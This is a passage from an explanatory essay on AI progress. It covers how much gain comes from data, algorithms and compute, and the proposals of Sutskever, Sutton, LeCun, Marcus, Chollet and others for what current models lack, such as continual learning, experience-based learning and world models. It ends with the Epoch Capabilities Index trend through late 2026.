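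*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), co-written by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, tested the first explanation by experiment. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the newest collection searched much more of the web and used a trained classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

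At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times more efficient and the newer recipe made it 3.7 times more efficient. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Better data and better recipes evidently solve some of the same problems, because Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, while independent gains would multiply to 44.

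This is the lowest of the yearly estimates, and there are good reasons to expect a higher figure for frontier models. The largest training run in the experiment used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Patel and Han note that small models benefit most from careful data selection because they have little capacity, while a very large model may do better with more text of lower quality. Their tests were also fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and different data would have done better on a programming test.

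Compute efficiency is also a narrow measure of a new method's value. Many inventions of those years stopped large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. They save little or no compute on a small model, but the largest runs could not have happened without them.

### A few changes that pay off at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain of 2012 to 2023 one invention at a time. They took a small modern transformer, replaced individual parts with older versions, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted improvement of 21.7 times over an older kind of network, but the measured improvement was only 7.9 times. Even after adding published estimates for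 changes they couldn't test, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times at this scale.

They found most of the missing improvement when they varied the amount of compute. The older network, an LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can look back directly at every earlier token. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The team extrapolated both networks' results to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and estimated that switching to transformers gave a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency at that scale.

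The other scale-dependent change was the move from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's. The two recipes perform similarly on small models, but Chinchilla's advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it made training 3.7 times more efficient at 2023 scale. All the other changes they included gave a combined gain of 2.6 times. The total efficiency gain was about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, and the two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of it on a log scale.

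This can mislead anyone who measures progress by date. In a simplified example, a method halves the compute needed at 10^20 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^23 FLOP, it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 16. A company that scales up from 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP over several years will seem to have improved its methods eightfold, even if its researchers have invented nothing.

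By the team's figures, the methods developed from 2012 to 2023 would have multiplied effective compute by only about 20 for someone working with 10^16 FLOP, compared with 3,360 at 2023 scale. The extra factor of 168 required both the new methods and the greater compute, so it cannot be credited to either alone. If compute also grew ten-million-fold, about 67% of the growth in effective compute came from compute alone, 12% from methods that would have helped at any scale, and 21% from the two together. These shares are rough because they combine figures from different studies, but they show how much the answer can depend on whether the overlap is credited to methods or to compute.

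The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The series gets 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always about twice as efficient as they are. A fast historical rate measured against an old method therefore doesn't guarantee improvement on the methods already in use.

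The large numbers come from a long extrapolation. The biggest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, and the team extended its curve to about 100,000 times more compute. Scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain when the team altered the difference between the LSTM and transformer curves by 25% either way, but the totals are sensitive to such changes. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at only 10 to 50 times at large scale. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have transformers.

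Better data probably explains part of the remaining gap. The team's total is still smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain by a factor of 6.5, and their experiments did not compare data sets. Ho adds that models improved over the most recent year he considered without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, but methods whose benefits appear only with more compute can't easily do so.

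### How much compute a discovery needs

Sutskever thinks people exaggerate the worry that a small laboratory may struggle to recognise important methods if they work well only at scale. His main evidence is that AlexNet used two GPUs and the transformer used 64. He told Patel that those 64 chips from 2017 amount to about two of today's, and that the reasoning work behind o1 arguably didn't use especially much compute either. He said that people in the 1990s had good ideas, but their computers were too small for them to convince anyone else. He thinks computers are now large enough for a convincing demonstration, and that ideas are scarcer.

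Patel replied that it had taken larger tests to show the transformer's value, and that a company with 50 ideas still has to work out which one is the next transformer. Sutskever said that proving a truly different idea does not require the largest computers available.

The LSTM experiments partly support him. The transformer was already about 8 times more efficient in very small models, so a laboratory with a few chips could have seen that it was promising, though not how promising. Other methods may be harder to spot. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a method might do worse than its rivals in small models but better in large ones. RL for reasoning may be a mild example, since the R1-Zero recipe worked poorly on a 32-billion-parameter model but well on the larger V3.

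The opposite mistake is also common. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A large laboratory can discard such an idea after an expensive test, but a small one could spend years on it.

OpenAI evidently considers such tests worth paying for. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5 cost less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Most of the rest probably went to experiments and other models. When Patel raised this spending, Sutskever replied that large companies split their research compute among many products and kinds of data, so each line of work gets much less than the total suggests. The total reflects the cost of competing at the frontier, and coming up with one good idea may cost far less.

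### The Bitter Lesson and the case against scaling

The dispute is older than language models. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods able to use more and more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. Many people cite the essay as an argument for compute over ideas, but it also favors looking for ideas that can make use of more compute. The transformer fits that description well, as a general design whose advantage grows with compute.

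Sara Hooker, who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance had become unreliable, and that small recent models often beat much larger old ones. The comparisons above support her second point. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did substantially better on MMLU, the academic exam. From this, Epoch AI estimates that methods improved by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

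That comparison holds compute constant, though, so it cannot show that more compute has stopped helping. A developer with gpt-oss-20b's methods and a hundred times the compute would presumably get an even better model. Small models may also get some of their ability from larger models that produced their training data, as DistilBERT did. Hooker's argument is strongest against anyone who judges a model by its training compute alone, such as a regulator with a fixed threshold, because the same compute produces a more capable model each year.

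### If AI systems do the research

Automated research would test how much new ideas can achieve without more compute. If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, they might find better methods, which would make them better researchers, and so on. Whether this process speeds up or slows down depends on what economists call the returns to research, r. When the total research done so far doubles, methods become 2^r times as efficient. If r is 1.5, they become 2.8 times as efficient, enough to run more than twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.5, they become only 1.4 times as efficient, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

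Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho points out that some assume methods improve 3-fold a year, and that using his own guess of 10-fold would raise those estimates. But the estimates also count gains from scaling up the transformer as the product of researchers' work. If those gains need larger training runs, automated researchers could not repeat them without more chips, and the true value of r is lower. Ho concluded that a runaway acceleration was less likely than he had thought, though he still gave about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in methods within a year.

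Better data could offer a way around the shortage of chips. Patel and Han report the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could make the kind of data improvements seen since 2019 simply by training models on different selections of text and testing them. The supply of web text limits this approach, and Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the broader objection that AI systems would run short of training data for real jobs, and concludes that this would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

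Automated researchers might have fewer ideas between them than their number suggests. When Patel asked what a company would gain from making copies of Sutskever, Sutskever said he expected diminishing returns, because research needs "people who think differently rather than the same." He said that today's pretrained models are all much alike because they learn from the same data.

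## What do researchers say is still missing?

Researchers who doubt that scaling alone will produce human-level AI disagree about what to add. Some want models that learn more from each example or keep learning while in use. Others want AI systems to learn from the results of their own actions, to predict those results, or to reason with explicit rules. Several run companies built on the approach they favor, which gives them a financial stake in it. Some of these approaches have worked in experiments, though mostly on systems far smaller than a frontier language model.

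### Learning more from fewer examples

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he considers this the most fundamental problem. A learner generalises well if it can handle cases that differ from its training examples. Patel divided the problem in two. Models are less sample-efficient, meaning they need far more examples than people do, and they are also harder to teach. A senior researcher can train a junior one by sharing code and talking through problems, without first building a series of automatically scored tasks.

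Language models need far more data than people do to learn. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on little text, estimate that a 13-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many. Sutskever granted that a teenager knows much less than a model, but said the teenager understands what they know more deeply and wouldn't make the same mistakes. He described a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when told about the second.

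Sutskever made a similar point when he compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. He called the models an even more extreme case, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate variations. Patel asked what had prepared a second student in the comparison, who needed only 100 hours, to learn so quickly. Sutskever said such students have "it", a quality he remembered in a fellow undergraduate, but this doesn't explain why they learn faster.

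Sutskever accepts that evolution helps explain why people quickly learn tasks that rely on vision, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is so good, and he suspects that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But our distant ancestors did no algebra or programming, so evolution can't have prepared us for those subjects in particular. He concludes that people probably have a better general way of learning than AI models do.

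This rules out inborn knowledge of calculus, but evolution may have provided broader abilities that mathematics depends on, such as language, planning and a sense of space. Sutskever himself suggested another inherited advantage. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions may be part of a built-in value function, which lets people judge how well they are doing long before the final result. If so, some of our sample efficiency is inherited, and it is unclear how much of that inherited part a better learning algorithm could reproduce.

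Sutskever said he had ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them freely, so outsiders can't test them. His company, Safe Superintelligence, is betting on such ideas. He also conceded that human neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make it harder for AI to match people.

Richard Sutton thinks models generalise poorly because of how they are trained. In an interview with Patel published on 26 September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*), he said that gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, finds a solution to the problems in the training data. If several solutions fit, he sees no reason the procedure would favour one that also works on new problems. In his view, researchers get good generalisation by trying different designs until one works.

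Patel objected that models had progressed from simple sums to olympiad mathematics, and that coding agents were getting better at choosing designs programmers like. Sutton replied that nobody knows exactly what these models saw in training. But his claim about gradient descent is too strong. Mathematicians have proved that in simple linear models, it can arrive at the solution with the smallest parameters even when others fit the data equally well. This often helps models generalise well, but doesn't guarantee it.

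The BabyLM contest partly tests how much text a model needs. In the first contest, in 2023, the best entries trained on at most 100 million words and scored higher on the organisers' language tests than models trained on trillions of words. These entries reread their text many times, which a child does not do. Models can evidently learn a lot of grammar from a human amount of text, but Sutskever had in mind skills far beyond grammar.

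### Learning on the job

A deployed language model can use what is in its current context, but its parameters usually stay the same. Patel has argued since mid-2025 that this makes it a poor substitute for an employee. In an essay that June, he imagined a saxophone teacher who dismisses each student after one mistake and leaves written advice for the next beginner. Users who try to improve a model by rewriting its instructions face a similar problem, because some skills are hard to write down.

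Karpathy said agents could not yet work like human employees partly because they lacked continual learning. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he compared a model's context to working memory and its parameters to a hazy recollection of its training text. He suspected that people use sleep to turn some of the day's experience into lasting knowledge, and said models have no equivalent.

Sutton thinks no amount of preparation could remove the need to keep learning, because the world is far more complex than any mind inside it. He calls this the big world hypothesis. Khurram Javed, his former student, argued for it in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He said that two equally complex systems cannot fully model each other, so neither can fully model a world that contains both. Each has to rely on approximations suited to the part of the world it is in, and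 revise them when it moves to another part.

Sutskever also told Patel that continual learning is important. He said a human being is not an AGI if the term means already knowing how to do everything. He imagined releasing a superintelligent system like an eager 15-year-old, ready to learn to be a doctor or a programmer. Patel pointed out that copies of such a system could learn different jobs and then pool their knowledge, and that the combined system might surpass people without redesigning itself.

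#### Why companies don't simply keep training

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores many skills in the same parameters, so changing them to fit a new example can damage old skills. Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on one example at a time destroys much of what it has learned. He credited Cursor, which makes programming tools, with a limited form of continual learning. As he understood it, Cursor collects data from many users and updates its autocomplete model on the whole batch. The model can learn what many users want this way, but it can't learn something specific from one user.

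In July 2026 Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on continual learning. Their first remedy gives every parameter its own step size. Ordinary gradient descent changes parameter w_i like this:

w_i ← w_i − η g_i

Here g_i is the gradient, which describes how the error changes with that parameter, and η is a step size shared by the whole network. Sutton would give each parameter its own step size, η_i, and have the network learn those values too. If a parameter important to an old skill had a step size of 0.00001 and a spare one had 0.01, the same gradient would move the first only a thousandth as far. Common training methods already scale the steps for different parameters, but they do so using recent gradients. Sutton wants the system to learn whichever step sizes help it keep learning.

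His second remedy, continual backprop, regularly adds new units with random parameters, because ordinary training uses up the variety a network starts with. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues tested ordinary networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. Networks trained with continual backprop kept their ability to learn.

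The experiment is good evidence for one half of the remedy, since it measured how well networks learned each new task, not how well they remembered the old ones. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", but he relies mainly on the separate step sizes to cure it. Javed doubts that the new algorithms could simply be switched on in an existing language model. A developer would have to train a new model from scratch, which makes a large-scale test expensive.

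In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and other researchers at Meta tested a related idea by teaching a small language model new facts and measuring how much its score fell on questions it could already answer. The score fell by 89% when they updated the whole model, by 71% when they used a common method that trains a small add-on, and by 11% when they updated only a few memory slots that were especially relevant to the new facts. The model learned about as many of the new facts with the last method as with the other two. This supports Sutton's view that training should change only the right parts of a network, though remembering facts is easier than learning a job.

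#### Whether a long context is enough

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier. He said broad training could give a model most of the skills it needs, and a million-token context could hold the details of a particular job. He saw longer contexts mainly as an engineering problem, and said Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. That is a lot of background for one project, but an employee works about twenty times as many hours in six months. A system can keep more material outside the context and look it up when needed. The forum post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* includes the related reply that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't.

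Context also stores far more detail per token than parameters do. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, has about 1.1 trillion bits of parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has roughly 0.07 bits of storage for each training token. For each token in its context, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, some 35 million times as much. This helps explain why models use a document in their context better than one in their training data. But at that rate, a million tokens of context would take about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model. Newer designs need less memory per token.

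Sutton and Javed accept the use of context, but they think a system must also be able to change its parameters. Javed gave the example of people who lose their internal sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. It is unclear whether notes and a long context could support such a deep change in an old skill. A good test would be to give the same job for months to two agents, one that updates its parameters and one that only keeps notes, then compare their progress on unfamiliar tasks.

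### Learning from experience

Some researchers think AI still needs a fuller form of reinforcement learning than companies use on language models. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and his former teacher Richard Sutton argue that imitating people can produce broad competence but not discoveries beyond existing human knowledge. They also expect high-quality human data to run out. An agent that learns from its own actions can keep generating new data, which becomes more useful as the agent improves.

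TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* summarises a proposed history of AI in three eras. Programs such as AlphaGo belonged to an era of simulation, GPT-3 began an era of human data, and AlphaProof, a 2024 mathematics system, began the era of experience.

The RL they want differs from most RL on language models in 2025 in several ways.

| | Usual RL on language models in 2025 | Silver and Sutton's proposal |
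|---|---|---|
| Experience | Separate tasks, with little carried over | One stream lasting months or years |
| Reward | A known answer, a test or a human judgement | Measured effects in the world |
| Actions | Mostly text, with some use of tools | Software, sensors and physical equipment |
| Reasoning | Mostly in human language | Any form the agent finds useful, including predictions from a world model |

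Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the results of their actions rather than from an expert's judgement in advance, because an expert may reject a good idea that looks strange. An expert who rates a cake recipe is judging it before anyone has baked it, whereas someone who has eaten the cake can report on the result. A user could also set a broader goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn heart rate, sleep and exercise data into a reward. If that reward encouraged the wrong behaviour, the user's later satisfaction would help correct it.

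#### Slow rewards

Real results can take a long time. If a health agent gets one reward a month, it receives only 12 a year, and RL already learns little from each final score. Like Sutskever, Sutton would use a value function. Patel raised the example of a founder who may wait ten years for a business to pay off, and Sutton replied that signs of progress reward the steps along the way. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed, calculates how much the agent's prospects have changed after one step:

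δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the predicted future reward before the step, V(s′) is the prediction after it, and r is any reward received during it. This version leaves out the usual discount for delayed rewards. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, and a first contract raises the founder's estimated chance of success from 10% to 15%. With no immediate reward, δ is 0.05, and the agent becomes slightly more likely to repeat the actions that won the contract.

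The agent can learn even more from what it observes besides rewards. Sutton divides the agent into four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function, a perception system that keeps track of the current situation, and a model that predicts what actions will do. The agent can train the model by comparing each prediction with what happens, even when it gets no reward. This answers the complaint that rewards carry too little information, but only if the agent can learn a good model of a complicated world.

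#### What AlphaProof shows

AlphaProof is the most impressive example in Silver and Sutton's paper. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more while practising with a program that checks proofs. It performed at medal level on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. RL evidently took it well beyond the human proofs it started with.

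Mathematical proof is also unusually easy for an AI to learn from, because the rules are fixed, each proof can be checked with certainty, and failed attempts do no damage. Five months after the paper came out, Sutton himself told Patel that mathematics differs from the physical world, where an agent has to discover what its actions will do. AlphaProof is therefore weak evidence that an agent could learn from years of messy experience.

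#### Whether to start with a language model

Patel thinks language models are a good starting point for this kind of learning. Imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it succeeds often enough for RL to reinforce what worked. Sutton disagrees. He says a language model learns what a person would say, has no goal in the world and does not change when events contradict its prediction. He argues that a starting belief is useful only if the system can check it against some standard of truth.

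Patel replied that RL can supply a goal, as it did for models that reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad. Sutton accepted that those systems had a goal but questioned how far their success would extend beyond mathematics. Drawing on his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he said researchers can in principle start with human knowledge and then let a system learn for itself, but in practice they become attached to the human knowledge and lose to people using more scalable methods.

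The results in Go support his view, because AlphaZero became stronger than AlphaGo without learning from human games. But a program that plays Go at random still finishes games with a winner, so it gets useful feedback from the start. A program that writes random text would almost never solve an olympiad problem, and even R1-Zero started from a pretrained model. For open-ended problems in language, the evidence so far favours Patel's view.

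The two men also disagreed about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so young people have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error, which people share with squirrels. He later told Sequoia Capital's hosts that a teacher can tell a child the answer is Paris, but can't show the child which muscle movements will produce the word. This is a good argument that people don't learn by imitation alone, but it doesn't show that machines have to learn in the same order. Sutton expects developers to copy trained agents instead of making each one learn from the beginning.

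Patel (2025) tried to reconcile the two views in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, a follow-up from early October. According to a Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, he compared human text to fossil fuels, which are limited but still helped civilisation reach a later stage. He described imitation as RL in which each episode lasts one token. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that work much as Sutton proposes.

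Silver and Sutton's paper is closer to Patel's position than the interview suggests. They welcome DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the change may already have begun, and argue that current technology is a strong enough foundation if researchers choose suitable algorithms. In a footnote, they also count adapting to feedback within the context as learning. By that definition, an agent that reads an error message and changes its plan is learning from experience, even though its parameters stay the same.

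Sutton has since taken a harder line. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet against today's AI models*, he and Javed left Keen Technologies, another AGI start-up, because they wanted to rethink deep learning entirely. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that Sutton's new lab, Oak Lab, hopes to run an agent on 20 watts. The planned agent would have a trillion parameters. Javed told Sequoia Capital that running it on 20 watts is impossible with current technology, because just storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more power.

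Sutton thinks an agent that used 2,000 watts today could use 20 watts in ten years if efficiency doubled every 18 months. The arithmetic is right, but the same trend would give only a tenfold improvement over five years, and Oak Lab still has to build the 2,000-watt version. Javed warns that results from the new approach will probably get worse before they get better. That is plausible for a different method, but it means investors can't treat poor early results as evidence that the idea is wrong. Silver has also founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

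### Predicting what actions will do

Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, thinks human-level AI needs world models that learn mainly from video and other sensory data. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. For example, a person can use one to predict that a cup near the edge of a table will fall if pushed, without having to push it.

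LeCun often compares the data a child receives with the data used to train a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10^14 bytes through its eyes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can't produce human-level AI. But bytes are a crude measure of what children learn. Much of what we see in one second is almost the same as in the second before, and people born blind still develop normal intelligence.

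He also argues that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token had an independent 1% chance of ruining an answer, a 1,000-token answer would be correct only about once in 23,000 attempts. But reasoning models can correct their own mistakes, so an error doesn't always ruin the rest of the answer. Their success on long mathematical problems is strong evidence against the simplest version of his argument.

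#### LeCun's alternative

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A video model that predicts every pixel wastes effort on details nobody could foresee, such as the exact movement of leaves. A JEPA first converts the present and future scenes into lists of numbers that represent their important features. It then tries to predict the future list from the present one and a planned action:

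error = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

E converts a scene into its representation, and P makes the prediction. The present scene is x, the future scene is y and the action is a. To plan, the system tries different actions in the model and picks those expected to bring it closest to its goal. Training needs a safeguard, because E could make the error zero by giving every scene the same representation.

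Meta tested this design in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). Its researchers trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. Given an image of the goal, the system controlled robot arms in laboratories it had not seen during training. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them elsewhere. The experiment showed that a system can plan with a learned model after training on little robot data. But moving one object is a short task, and the experiment did not show that the same method can learn to plan a journey or run a business.

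Other researchers had already combined learned models with planning. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that AI had no examples of this, though he admitted there might be a counterexample. His own paper with Silver cites one, DeepMind's MuZero, which learned the dynamics of Atari games, chess and Go and used them to choose moves. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that plan with abstractions they have discovered themselves. A traveller, for example, plans to take a flight without planning each muscle movement on the way to the airport. Oak Lab hopes to build agents that discover such abstractions, but this part of its plan is still a proposal.

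#### Whether language models already have world models

Patel told Sutton that predicting trillions of tokens had forced language models to build good models of the world. Sutton replied that they model what people say about the world. An experiment with the board game Othello lends Patel some support. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of Othello moves and found that it developed an internal representation of the board. When they changed that representation, the transformer's predicted moves changed to match.

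A text-trained model can therefore learn more than surface patterns, at least in a simple world with complete records. This doesn't show that a larger model can predict how an unfamiliar object will behave in a robot's hand. The Indian Express groups LeCun with Sutton and reports that researchers in this camp consider scaling laws broken. Their main arguments don't depend on this claim, because a language model could learn too little about the consequences of its own actions even if its loss kept falling exactly as predicted.

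### Explicit rules and program search

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data. For example, a network trained on examples of adding one to a number may fail on numbers far larger than those it has seen, while the explicit rule "add one to x" works for any number. Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. This approach attracted considerable support in AAAI's survey.

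In June 2025 he cited *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers, as strong evidence for his view. The researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy collapsed on large enough puzzles, even when they gave the models a correct algorithm.

Critics replied that the test partly measured the ability to write out long lists. A puzzle with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so ten discs require 1,023 and fifteen require 32,767. A person would also make mistakes copying out that many moves. Models allowed to write a program instead can solve the puzzle with a few lines of code.

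Marcus counts that as support for his own position, because the program is a symbolic system. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "neurosymbolic" means. Leading AI companies have already adopted the idea on a large scale if it includes any language model that uses a code interpreter, but they mostly have not if symbols must be part of how the model itself represents the world.

In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion geometry system scored 28 out of 42 points on math olympiad problems using formal mathematical languages. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 on that year's problems while reasoning in ordinary language. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems were different, but the 2025 result shows that a gold-medal score doesn't require formal reasoning. Formal reasoning still has the advantage that a program can check every step.

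#### Chollet's search for programs

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. By that standard, a high score after practice on millions of similar problems is weak evidence of intelligence. Each of his ARC puzzles shows a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, which the test-taker must apply to a new case. Frontier models have now solved nearly all of the puzzles in the first version.

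Chollet proposes searching for a short program that explains the examples. A programming language with 50 operations allows about 10^17 programs of ten steps, too many to try. If a neural network could reliably narrow the choice at each step to three operations, only about 59,000 programs would remain, and the system could run each one to check whether it fits the examples. Chollet also wants the system to save useful pieces of program for later problems, so that it gets better at learning. He co-founded the company Ndea in 2025 to develop this approach.

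Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a successful example of program search, though it does not follow Chollet's whole plan. Gemini models generate changes to a program, another program scores the results, and the system keeps the best versions for further changes. In tests on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. However, it only works on problems whose solutions a computer can score. It also relies on large language models, so its success is not a reason to abandon scaling.

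### One or two breakthroughs, or several

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said at an Axios event in December 2025 that companies must push the scaling of current systems as far as possible, because these systems will be at least a key component of AGI. He said scaling alone might be enough, but he thought one or two more breakthroughs would probably be needed. He has said that current systems lack abilities such as continual learning, better memory and long-term planning.

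Hassabis's company can afford to pursue both scaling and new ideas, with Gemini for large-scale training and separate teams working on world models and other research. His position is sensible if nobody knows which approach will work, but it is hard to prove wrong, because he could count continual learning as a breakthrough if it required a new kind of network, or as ordinary progress if engineers achieved it with longer contexts and better notes.

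In his October 2025 interview, Karpathy predicted a major update to the algorithms for training language models, followed by perhaps three to five more. Besides continual learning, he wanted agents that could use computers reliably and handle images and other kinds of data better. He thought models memorise too much, and he wanted to remove much of their factual knowledge and keep a small "cognitive core" that reasons well and looks up the facts it needs. He also suggested that models could write material for one another, as people do in a culture, and set one another increasingly difficult problems.

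Karpathy thought these deficits would take about a decade to work through, but he expected large neural networks to remain the basis of AI. Sutton, by contrast, thinks companies have started in the wrong place. Their disagreement affects how much of today's investment would remain useful, because a laboratory that followed Karpathy's advice could add each new method to its existing models, while one that followed Sutton's would have to train a new kind of system from scratch.

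Karpathy doesn't think new algorithms will be enough on their own. In 2022 he rebuilt a handwriting recogniser that LeCun had developed in 1989. Using the same data and methods developed in the 33 years since, he cut its errors by more than half. To reduce them much further, he needed more data and a larger network.

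## Did AI progress slow down, as some experts expected?

AI progress did not slow down between the start of 2025 and November 2026 on the broadest measures of what models can do. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose about as fast after GPT-5 as before it, and the newest model is above the trend. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete grew until METR's tests could no longer measure it properly. Forecasts of a plateau have done badly so far, but some optimists also got their dates wrong, and the gains in everyday work look smaller than the gains in test scores.

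### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining more than three dozen benchmarks, with at least four scores for each model, according to Epoch AI. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams, as Epoch AI explains. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

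expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI fits all three to the available results. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 165 should score 82%, and one at 180 should score 95%. The first 15-point gain in capability adds 32 percentage points to the score and the second adds only 13, so scores can level off while models are still improving steadily. When that happens, harder benchmarks provide most of the information about capability.

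Epoch AI set the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum and its units are arbitrary, so a straight line on the index shows steady gains in score, but not necessarily in how useful the models are.

The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. A later Epoch AI analysis found that since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first versions of o1, the best score had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. To check that the acceleration was real, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of faster progress.

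| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 to 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Astra's score is given as a range because Epoch AI recalculates the index as results come in. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives 166, while *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives 169. Scores therefore rose by between 15 and 18 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, at or slightly above the earlier trend, and by about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2.

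Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, about two months after Astra. On the trend of 14 points a year, the best score should have risen 2 to 3 points in that time, but it rose 5. Bogaart and colleagues say this is above the trend, but call it "just one data point". The single score also hides differences between subjects. By Lee's figures, Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, 3 points behind the older Claude Fable 5.1.

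### METR's time horizons

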